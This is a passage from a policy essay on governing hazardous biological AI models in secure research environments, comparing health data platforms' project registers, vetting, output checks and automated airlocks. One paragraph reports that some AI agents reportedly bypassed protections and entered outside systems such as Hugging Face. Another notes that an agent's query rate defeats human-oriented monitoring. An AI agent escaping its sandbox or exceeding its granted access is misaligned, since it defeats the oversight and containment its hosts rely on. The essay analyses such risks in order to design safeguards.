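| Model | Accuracy on versions used in training | Accuracy on new versions | Likely result of a membership test | Value to a rival company |
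|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which memorised its data | 99% | 55% | Fails | Mostly the measurements it memorised |
| B, which learned the pattern | 90% | 90% | Passes | Good predictions for enzymes nobody has measured |

Model B passes because it treats familiar and new versions alike, which is also why a rival would want it. The same would be true of a model that predicted how a virus spreads. Differential privacy does not solve this problem, because the noise it adds does not hide a pattern that appears in thousands of records.

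Membership tests could still help an enclave protect its datasets. If a researcher trained a harmless-looking model on restricted measurements, a test might show that exporting the weights would also export some of those measurements. To find out whether the model is dangerous, the host would have to measure what it can do and compare that with existing tools, as Pannu and colleagues recommend. The host would also have to test the model after further training, since retraining improved Evo 2's predictions about human viruses. Keeping the weights inside the enclave avoids the retraining problem, because the host controls any further training.

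An enclave could test models for hazards inside the environment, as medConfidential recommends for the clinical safety of health models. However, the results might be sensitive if they showed exactly what a model does well.

### AI agents under a researcher's account

A researcher may ask an AI assistant to write her code, or have an AI agent run a whole analysis under her account. The four health platforms wrote their conduct rules for human users, who take the course, sign the agreement and lose access if they break it.

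Their other rules settle some uses of AI indirectly. Genomics England's desktop has no internet access, so a researcher there cannot reach an assistant on a company's server and would have to bring one in through the airlock. OpenSAFELY's methods policy bars large language models without written permission. But its users write their programs outside the platform on dummy data, so an assistant could help with the code without seeing a patient's record. On All of Us, pasting participants' records into an outside chatbot would break the ban on copying them. These rules cover where the software runs and what it may read, but not how much an approved agent may do without asking.

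In October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents and said their autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". It had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents, after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and entered outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The ICO did not name any health data platform among those systems, but a host cannot assume that an agent will stay inside a workspace designed to contain people.

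Vetting under "safe people" still identifies someone to hold responsible, but it does not show that the agent is safe. A researcher's training does not affect how her software behaves, and the risk of losing a career does not deter an agent. Feldman and colleagues' behavioural monitoring also becomes harder, because an agent's normal query rate would look like an attack if it came from a person. At 50 queries a minute, an agent could collect the scores of all 5,700 enzyme versions in under two hours.

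It makes more sense to treat the agent as imported software, under "safe settings". The host could give it a query limit of its own, no right to submit exports, and a separate login so that the log distinguishes its actions from the researcher's. A researcher who let the agent use her login would in effect be lending it her account. For a hazardous model, the host could at first allow agents only to draft code for submission, and have a person read the code before it runs.

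## Public registers of projects and secrecy about hazards

Outsiders cannot see the private logs a host uses to monitor its users, so they depend on what the host publishes to monitor the host itself. All four health platforms publish a register of the projects that use their data, so outsiders can see which uses each host allowed under "safe projects".

### Why health platforms name their users

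UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to health research in general, and nobody asks them about individual studies. According to its *Access Procedures* (2022), UK Biobank promised in return to keep all uses consistent with its stated aims, protect volunteers' anonymity, ensure projects have scientific and ethics approval, and publish information about how researchers use the data. Volunteers who dislike what they learn can withdraw, and some have.

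OpenSAFELY relies on its register even more, because it does not ask patients for consent. Its *Approved Projects* explains that emergency powers during the pandemic let projects 1 to 155 use the GP records of patients who had opted out of such sharing. When the legal basis changed in June 2023, 97 projects still running could continue on the old terms. Patients who had opted out cannot undo this, but they can use the register to find out which studies may have included them.

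All of Us publishes each researcher's name, institution and role so that participants know who is using their data. The 21st Century Cures Act also requires it to make this information public.

A register may also discourage trivial or purely commercial projects, because applicants know that participants can read what they plan to do. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

### One entry from each register

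| Platform and project | People named | Detail | Date shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank: testing equations that predict cancer risk | Lead researcher and institution | Five-paragraph summary, linked paper | Start date, 7 August 2018 |
| Genomics England: breast cancer and ancestry | Project lead | Short summary | Project date, 22 February 2023 |
| All of Us: eczema and temperature | Researcher, with role and institution | Question, methods, expected findings, data tier | None |
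| OpenSAFELY: care of people with chronic kidney disease | Two study leads and their institution | Background, aim and methods | None |

The All of Us entries are in principle the most detailed, but researchers write their own and the quality varies. The eczema researcher says she will combine health records with public weather data, and expects flare-ups on the hottest and coldest days. In another entry in All of Us' *Research Projects Directory* (2025), a student gives the same answer to the questions about the aim and the expected findings: "To check the effect of medication on bipolar disorders." The directory listed 17,073 active projects in March 2025, including copies of tutorials, so few readers could read them all.

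Genomics England has two versions of its register. According to Genomics England's *For the public*, everyone can see that a project exists, but only members of its research network can read the full details. Members of the public can email to ask for more details. OpenSAFELY is the most open of these environments because it also publishes every user's code (Bennett Institute, *OpenSAFELY in brief*, 2025).

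The UK Biobank entry describes a 12-month project to test cancer equations, but the linked paper appeared in *Thorax*, a respiratory journal, and is tagged "infections". UK Biobank's procedures allow it to extend a project's scope, which may explain the mismatch. The entry doesn't mention an extension, so readers can't tell whether there was one.

### How campaigners used UK Biobank's register

In 2023 UK Biobank's chief executive invited the campaign group medConfidential to examine the biobank's processes and then, by the group's account, withdrew his cooperation. The group instead copied the public register into a spreadsheet and began looking up applicants, as it recounts in *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026).

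The first applicant medConfidential checked was Flying Troika, a company whose website advertised AI services for finance, insurance and many other industries. According to the group, the company had two employees and its registered office was a house in California. The group asked what checks UK Biobank had made and whether anyone had sent medical records to the house. Readers could not tell from the register whether records had been sent, because UK Biobank does not publish whether a project works on the platform, downloads data or receives samples. A two-person company can do legitimate health research, and nothing in the group's account shows that this one misused any data.

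In May 2024 medConfidential counted at least seven projects at Chinese institutions among the 20 most recent on UK Biobank's register. A year later The Guardian reported on Chinese researchers' access to the data. According to medConfidential, both the newspaper and UK Biobank's own website showed that UK Biobank had supplied data to an organisation already under sanctions. UK Biobank had said it checked all researchers against international sanctions lists, and the group asked what that meant in practice.

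This account comes from one side of a long dispute, a campaign group that says it has no confidence in UK Biobank's leaders. But its questions were specific, and it could ask them only because UK Biobank had named the users of its data.

UK Biobank could also make the register less useful without closing it. According to medConfidential, UK Biobank added no new projects to the register from July 2024 until mid-2025, although it was still approving them. When it launched a new website, it listed the missing projects and some older ones that it had never published. The group says a project page disappeared at the launch and returned weeks later, and this appears to be the page for the cancer project in the table. The group now keeps its own archive.

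The register did not reveal the 2026 data listings, and no list of approved researchers would have included the people who borrowed colleagues' accounts. A register is a check on the host's decisions, and only indirectly on what users do afterwards.

### The case for secrecy

A list of projects on hazardous biology could itself cause harm. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes several ways true information can be harmful. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genome. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for someone able to work out the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to facts that are already public, because an attacker with thousands of options learns which ones experts take seriously.

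A public register would rarely contain hazardous data, but it could easily reveal a hazardous idea or draw attention to one. Suppose a trusted research environment's register includes the project "Why changes at position 87 help a laundry enzyme work in cold water". A rival detergent company that read the title could skip most of its search. A vaguer title that still named the enzyme would reveal less, but if four laboratories registered projects on the same obscure enzyme in one year, the rival would know it was worth studying. If the projects were about a virus, the entries that required the strictest approval would amount to a list of the questions specialists consider most dangerous.

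There is some evidence that attackers notice such signals. In a 1999 memo found on a computer that a Wall Street Journal reporter bought in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept warning how easy they were to make. Public warnings like these reach far more people than a project register does.

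The register would also identify account holders, whom someone could bribe, threaten or deceive to use a hazardous model without passing the checks. OpenSAFELY shares study leads' email addresses so that readers can ask about their work. This is helpful for subjects such as kidney research, but it would be reckless to do the same for a hazardous model.

Secrecy achieves less when the information is already public. The NIH publishes the titles, abstracts and lead researchers of the grants it funds, and most academics publicize their research interests. Leaving an academic virologist's name off a register therefore protects her only a little, though it conceals that she has an account. Companies publish much less about their research, so their entries would give the public the most new information and would also help attackers the most.

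### Problems that secrecy hides

Secrecy also protects hosts and laboratories from embarrassment. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from bacteria on the US select agent list, and the university did not report the infection, although the rules required it to. The public found out in 2007 because the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, obtained the university's documents through public-records requests. The group found the problem before the regulator did, even though the regulator had inspectors and legal powers. Federal officials then suspended select agent research at the university, which later paid a $1 million penalty.

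Secrecy can also lead to duplicated work, because two laboratories that cannot see each other's projects may both make the same measurements. In health research this mostly wastes money, and UK Biobank sets no limit on how many teams may study the same data. With a dangerous virus, duplication would also create a second set of hazardous results that could leak.

Secrecy may also lead other governments to suspect weapons work. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects, one of which had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The US described the work as defensive, but had left it out of the yearly declarations that countries exchange under the Biological Weapons Convention. Critics argued that the US would have been deeply suspicious of another country that did the same. A closed enclave holding pandemic-virus data, run by or for a government,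 could raise similar suspicion.

Bostrom adds that a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea can backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. A gap in an otherwise complete register could have this effect.

### Ways to publish part of a register

| What the host publishes | Whether outsiders can question a project | Whether laboratories can avoid duplication | What an attacker could learn |
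|---|---|---|---|
| Institution and purpose, without the method | Yes, in general terms | Rarely | Which institutions have access |
| Full entries after a delay | Only afterwards | Not while the work is under way | Earlier questions and users |
| Nothing, but an oversight body sees everything | No, so the body must do it | Yes, if the body warns them | Nothing, unless the register leaks |
| Yearly totals | No | No | Little, if the totals are large enough |

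A register could list only each project's institution and purpose. The China Kadoorie Biobank, a large health study, already publishes a short list with each project's title, reference number and recipient institution, but one title reveals that the team will build a genetic risk score for colorectal cancer and apply it to screening, which is most of the method. An enclave would therefore have to make researchers choose a purpose from fixed categories, such as "vaccine design" or "testing a model's accuracy". Campaigners could still have asked the Flying Troika questions under this design, because they started from the applicant's name and needed no details of its methods. The register would give a scientist too little information to argue that a particular experiment was too dangerous.

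Publishing register entries two or three years late would hide current work from attackers, and researchers might be more careful if they knew that others would eventually read their plans. But if an experiment went wrong before its entry appeared, outsiders would have had no chance to object to it. Delays also tend to grow. UK Biobank listed no new projects for a year, until it launched a website, and outsiders had no date to hold it to. An enclave should set the publication date when it approves a project and require a written reason for any extension. Some entries would never be safe to publish in full, and for those the host could publish only the project's purpose.

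A host could give its full register of projects to a small oversight body with security clearance, whose members could read every method, notice when two teams planned the same work and ask the questions that campaigners ask of health platforms. Hosts already take some advice in private. UK Biobank has discussed certain categories of applicants with the National Protective Security Authority and a government team that advises universities on foreign collaborations. However, the public would have to trust the oversight body. In 2019 *Science* reported that a US health department panel had approved two projects that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The department had announced neither decision and kept the panel's reviews private, partly to protect commercially sensitive information, so scientists who opposed the work could not examine the reasoning. An enclave's overseers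 should therefore be independent of the host, unlike UK Biobank's oversight committee, and publish regular reports under their own names.

The US Federal Select Agent Program has published annual reports, starting with the one for 2015, on the number and type of registered laboratories, inspections, and reported thefts, losses and releases. A 2002 law stops federal agencies from releasing, under freedom of information law, documents that would show which laboratory holds which agent. Readers can therefore see whether accidents are becoming more common, but not whether one laboratory is responsible for most of them.

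An enclave with few users would find it harder to publish totals safely. If 40 laboratories were spread over ten research topics and four countries, a table of topics by country would have 40 cells, with an average of one laboratory in each. Disclosure control would be useful here, because the aim is to hide who is doing what. The host could merge topics, round the counts and guard against people working out a laboratory's details by comparing one year's table with the next.

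### People who never agreed to the risk

UK Biobank's volunteers chose to take part and can withdraw, but people put at risk by research on a dangerous virus have no such choice. They can influence that research only through politicians, regulators, courts and the press, which can do little about projects they have never heard of. The case for giving the public some information is therefore stronger for this research than for research on health records.

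The public's lack of consent to the risk of hosting hazardous models does not justify publishing everything about them. The public did not agree to the risk from a revealing register either, and would suffer just as much if an attacker learned something from it. To judge the host, people mostly need information about its oversight, such as who approves projects, how many they refuse and what has gone wrong, and very little of that would help someone make a weapon.

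The designs work best together. An enclave could publish each project's institution and broad purpose when it approves the project, keep researchers' names and methods in a full register for independent overseers, and release more after a fixed period. It could list its harmless projects in the same format, so that having an entry would not mark a project as among the most dangerous. Anyone should be able to ask the overseers to review an entry, as readers of All of Us' *Projects by researcher* can through a "request a review" link. The overseers could then examine the unpublished method, and publish how many requests they received and how many projects they changed or stopped as a result.

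## Whether project-by-project approval can serve mass use of biological AI

An enclave with 40 client laboratories could have a person read every application and every export. A popular protein model might have a million users, and none of the four health platforms has operated at that scale. A dash in the table means the figure is missing.

| | UK Biobank | Genomics England | All of Us | OpenSAFELY |
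|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 28,582 emailed at the closure (April 2026); about 16,500 used the platform (2025) | 600 active a month, the minimum its next platform must support | More than 17,000 registered (June 2025) | Analysts from 32 organisations (December 2024) |
| Projects | About 1,200 with downloaded data (April 2026); total — | — | 17,073 active, including copies of tutorials (March 2025) | 200 approved (2025) |
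| Time to approval | No new applications during the closure | Up to 10 working days to join; project approval — | Median of 28.6 hours for a person, with no approval of projects (2024) | 54 days from the application deadline to the GP advisers' support (2026) |
| Export requests | None before the closure, because nobody checked exports | — | None for routine results | 447 in 16 months (2021–22) |
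| Checkers | More than 80 needed, by its own estimate | A team, plus a committee of six | None for routine results | Core team of 12 (2023) |
| Time for a check | — | Up to 7 working days, sometimes 10 | None | 91% within seven days (2021–22) |

None of the platforms has combined tens of thousands of users with human review of every project and every export. UK Biobank approved projects but did not check exports, and All of Us does neither in advance. OpenSAFELY does both, but it averaged only about 28 export requests a month over the period in the table. Genomics England also does both, but for far fewer users than UK Biobank.

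### One checker for 357 researchers

UK Biobank estimated that manual checks would require more than 80 full-time staff, which gives a rough idea of what that combination would take. It emailed 28,582 researchers, so 80 staff would mean one checker for about every 357 researchers.

UK Biobank had reason to prefer a high estimate because it was explaining why it had waited for automation. UK Biobank's *"Airlock" Output Checking System* (2026), the notice inviting companies to build its decision engine, calls manual checking "neither desirable nor feasible". The notice cites 5,000 publications based on the data in the past year. Eighty checkers would each handle only about 62 of those papers a year, with more than three working days for each. That seems like more time than a few tables and charts would need.

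But researchers export much more than they publish. On OpenSAFELY, two people review each request, and each usually spends less than half an hour on it. If a full-time checker works 1,600 hours a year, 80 checkers could handle about 128,000 requests a year at half an hour per reviewer. That is four or five for each researcher UK Biobank emailed. Researchers could plausibly make that many requests, since they also want to export drafts, figures for colleagues and results that never reach a journal.

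The next table applies the same ratio to larger groups, assuming that each checker costs £50,000 a year.

| Users | Checkers | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | £150,000 |
| 28,582 | 80 | £4 million |
| 100,000 | 280 | £14 million |
| 1,000,000 | 2,800 | £140 million |

A protein model with a million users would therefore need about 2,800 checkers. They would cost more in one year than the £100 million in public funding for the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab.

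### Why the real number could be very different

The number of users depends on who is counted. When UK Biobank released its whole genomes, UKRI reported more than 30,000 registered researchers from over 90 countries, which is more people than UK Biobank emailed over two years later. SC Media put the number shut out by the closure at more than 20,000. If only the 16,500 people who used the platform in 2025 would have exported anything, the ratio falls to one checker for every 206 researchers. At that ratio, a million active users would need about 4,850 checkers.

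Reviewing answers would be a larger problem, because people query a model far more often than they export a table. If each of the million users sent ten queries a week, the host would receive 520 million a year. A reviewer who spent one minute on each answer would check 96,000 a year, so the host would need about 5,400 reviewers. Many scientists would send thousands of queries in an afternoon, since ranking large numbers of candidate proteins is one of the main uses of such a model.

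A minute would also be too short to review anything difficult. Few people have the expertise to review biological hazards, and most of them have their own research to do.

HIC Services, another TRE operator, warns researchers in *Requesting work (outputs) out of the TRE* that its staff take longer to check AI models than other outputs, even though the only concern is privacy. The staff may ask for a description of the variables, datasets and programs behind a model, and they simulate attacks on it to see what it discloses. A host would therefore need more staff per request than UK Biobank's estimate implies, unless it banned model exports as Genomics England does.

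Besides checking, a host has to answer support requests. UK Biobank's support team gets about 750 a week, 35% of them about applications and registration. At the same rate per user, a million users would send about 26,000 requests a week, including more than 9,000 about applications and registration. Software could answer many of these, but probably not those from scientists at institutions the host doesn't know.

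### Restricting a small share of biology

Supporters of an enclave can reply that most biological AI would never enter it. Carter and Butchello write that many tools do not add significantly to biosecurity risk. The Biosecurity Data Levels would leave perhaps 99% of data unrestricted, though that figure is a guess.

However, the share of biological data that is restricted is a poor guide to the share of users who would want access to it. A restricted influenza dataset could be a tiny fraction of all biological data, and every group that designs influenza vaccines could still want to use it.

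| Share of a million users who need restricted tools | Users | Checkers at UK Biobank's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 28 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 280 |

The reply works if the share is 1% or less, because a national programme could pay the 28 people needed, although it might struggle to find that many with the right expertise. At 10%, the programme would need more than three times the number of staff that UK Biobank considered too many.

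About 200 institutions came to hold "rare" exemptions from UK Biobank's download ban, which suggests that a category meant for exceptional cases can grow. The comparison with an enclave is loose, because those institutions wanted to escape a restriction rather than enter a restricted area. It still gives an enclave's host a reason to estimate demand by surveying laboratories rather than from the size of the dataset.

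The host can also reduce the work by offering a model through an API, for which Carter and Butchello would require lighter checks. Some of the experts they interviewed said that an API with basic user checks makes it harder for large language models and other bots to reach the tool. Such checks also help the host plan staffing, because a host that cannot tell people from bots does not know how many users it has.

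### Clearing people and institutions

All of Us clears each researcher once and then lets them start projects without further approval, which is much quicker than approving each project. UK Biobank checks the institution, the researcher and the project. According to UK Biobank's oversight committee, an institution must have a record of legitimate health research and operate from a country that is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background and run every name through sanctions software. The Ethox Centre, an ethics research group, reviews the applications, and UK Biobank's access committee can refer difficult ones to its ethics advisers or a group of participants.

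Reviewing projects is slow for applicants, but it takes fewer staff than reviewing outputs. Spending an hour on each of the 17,073 active projects on All of Us would occupy about 11 full-time people for a year, and spending a full working day on each would occupy about 80. Many of those projects are copies of tutorials, which nobody would need to review. A host with tens of thousands of users could therefore staff project approval, provided it did not also try to review every output.

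The benefit of project approval depends on whether researchers keep to the approved plan. The committee acknowledges that some have used UK Biobank's data for purposes it had not approved, including some that would not qualify as health research. Because UK Biobank looks for such uses in publications, it learns of them only after the work is finished, if at all. The host of a hazardous model would need to compare queries with the stated purpose while the project was running.

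Approving institutions instead of individual projects moves much of the work to universities and companies, which know their own staff. But about 700 institutions with expired contracts had not confirmed to UK Biobank that they had deleted its data. An institution can sign an agreement with a single decision, but someone there must then keep track of people and files for years to enforce it.

UK Biobank has responded to the data listings with more vetting. Caixin reports that UK Biobank will review the identity, qualifications and data-management ability of both researchers and institutions, and will monitor and punish misuse more actively. Collins has also warned researchers that publishing participants' data alongside their code is a material breach of contract and will lead to sanctions. These measures add work for each institution but not for each query, so they remain practical at a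 scale where output checks do not.

A host could reduce the number of applications by approving a programme of work rather than each project separately, such as one laboratory's influenza vaccine research for three years. But the broader the approval, the more queries would fit the stated purpose, and the harder it would be for a reviewer to use that purpose to spot suspicious ones.

### Automating the checks

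UK Biobank's tender notice argues that manual checks are expensive, cannot keep up with its growth and do not provide a "failsafe". Its planned replacement has two parts. The "Data Trust Engine" will inspect a file and score how much it could reveal about participants, using transparent rules with adjustable thresholds. The "Researcher Behaviour Engine" will score how credible the researcher is, based on records from UK Biobank's systems. Together they will rate each export:

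- green files pass;
- red files fail;
- amber files are unclear, and the researcher's score determines how human review of them works.

The behaviour score would have been little help in two of the three cases behind the 2026 listings, because the culprits reportedly used colleagues' accounts and the software would have scored those colleagues instead. Transparent rules let an honest researcher see why a table failed and correct it, but they also let a dishonest one adjust a file until it passes. The behaviour engine might detect the repeated attempts if they all come from one account.

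In the notice, the quality of the data engine counts for 25% of a bidder's score, the behaviour engine for 10% and price for 30%. The notice sets no maximum error rate, though the accompanying specification may.

Companies already sell similar systems. Lifebit (2026), which has supplied research software to Genomics England, announced a new version of its automated airlock four days after UK Biobank closed its platform. It calls the product "the only fully automated airlock in the world". The software blocks files with small counts or personal information, and it combines the risk in the data with signals about the researcher's behaviour. But it can send a file to a person for review, so "fully automated" seems to describe the sorting rather than every decision. The announcement is a sales document, and the fact that the system is automated does not show that its decisions are accurate.

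A host needs to know two error rates before it relies on such software, namely how many harmful files the software passes and how many harmless ones it stops. Suppose 128 of UK Biobank's hypothetical 128,000 yearly requests contain participants' records. If the software catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 10% of the rest, the results are:

| | Files | Stopped | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With participants' records | 128 | 122 | 6 |
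| Harmless | 127,872 | 12,787 | 115,085 |

People would then review about 12,900 files instead of 128,000. At one hour per file, that would take eight people instead of 80. But six files of participants' records would leave the platform each year without anyone looking at them. Human checkers would miss some too, so the host should give them and the automated check the same test files and compare the results.

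The same error rates would be unworkable for a heavily used model. If software wrongly stopped 10% of 520 million answers, people would have to review 52 million of them. At a minute each, that would take about 540 full-time reviewers. To manage with five or six, the host would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1%.

Measuring the error rates would be harder too. UK Biobank knows what a participant's record looks like, so it can plant real records in test files and count how many the software finds. The host of a biological model could plant known dangerous sequences, but finding most of those would not show that the software can recognise new ones, which Feldman and colleagues expect comparison with known pathogens to miss.

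### Refusals and trusted access

A host that serves the public has to automate nearly all its decisions. Developers of general-purpose AI systems do this for biology with filters that check every query and refuse some. Some developers also offer fewer restrictions to vetted life scientists, and people decide once for each scientist who asks for an exception.

That division of labour requires far fewer staff. If 1% of a million users applied for trusted access, the developer would receive 10,000 applications. Spending an hour on each would take about six full-time staff, and spending a day on each would take 47. Reading every answer would require thousands of reviewers.

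But most of the remaining risk then comes from people with exceptions, because the filter no longer protects against them in the same way and vetting cannot establish what they intend. A developer could keep the filter running on their accounts and have it alert a reviewer instead of refusing. If 10,000 accounts each sent ten queries a week and the filter flagged 1% of those queries, it would produce 1,000 alerts a week, which a small team could examine for several minutes each.

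The filter would also inconvenience honest scientists who never apply. A false refusal matters little to a casual user, but a virologist halfway through an analysis may have to wait for approval or switch to a model with no filter.

Developers of specialised models already give different users different levels of access, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3. According to Carter and Butchello, EvolutionaryScale provides ESM3 through an API and has openly released a smaller version for academic research. They note that companies often consider responsible development, security and possible misuse when deciding how to manage access.

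### Models that anyone can download

A user who finds the enclave too slow can download an open model instead. Carter and Butchello warn that once a developer has fully released a model, some version of it will probably always be available. Outsiders can then retrain it, as the experiment with Evo 2 showed.

Open models therefore limit how much inconvenience researchers will accept from an enclave. Suppose a laboratory needs an average of 20 tests to find a useful protein with the enclave's model and 25 with an open model. At ten tests a week, the enclave's model would save half a week, so the laboratory would not wait two months for approval. If it needed 500 tests with the open model, the enclave's model would save 48 weeks and the wait would be worthwhile.

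Most of the laboratories that leave would be honest ones with deadlines to meet. The enclave's staff could no longer see their work, and would have less ordinary activity to compare with a suspicious account. An attacker could leave just as easily, and would have a stronger reason to, because the enclave logs queries.

Open alternatives exist for some of UK Biobank's data too. UK Biobank's contractor obtained five datasets from sellers on Xianyu, four of which were summary statistics that anyone could have downloaded for free from American or European websites.

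An enclave is most useful for a model whose advantage comes from data that outsiders cannot get, such as new laboratory measurements of what virus variants do. A competitor with the same code but without those measurements could not easily reproduce the model. If open models trained on public sequences catch up, the host would keep paying for controls that protect less and less. The host should regularly compare its model with the best open ones and relax the restrictions when the difference no longer matters.

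### The scale at which people can review the work

Full TRE governance, with approval of every project and human review of every export, is practical when a few dozen laboratories are training models on restricted data. Suppose 40 laboratories have five users each, and each user makes 4.5 export requests a year, as in the UK Biobank calculation. Even if two specialists each spent four hours on every one of the 900 requests, the work would need fewer than five full-time staff. These reviewers could take far more care than a health platform's checkers and still reply within a week or so, as long as the requests did not all arrive at once.

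If several thousand scientists queried a hazardous model through an API, the host could still approve each person and each broad purpose. It could not read every answer, so it would have to combine query limits with software that selects a small number of answers for review. This is the least certain case because it depends on the software recognising dangerous answers. Until the host has tested the software on designs that were not used to develop it, it would be safer to admit only as many users as its specialists can supervise, and to have the others submit code and receive summary results.

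With hundreds of thousands of users, project-by-project approval would mostly delay harmless work. Carter and Butchello would let everyone use the API without approval for tools in their two lowest risk levels. If a model is too dangerous to open to everyone and has too many users for its host to supervise, the host can offer the public a weaker version and keep the full model for a group small enough to vet.
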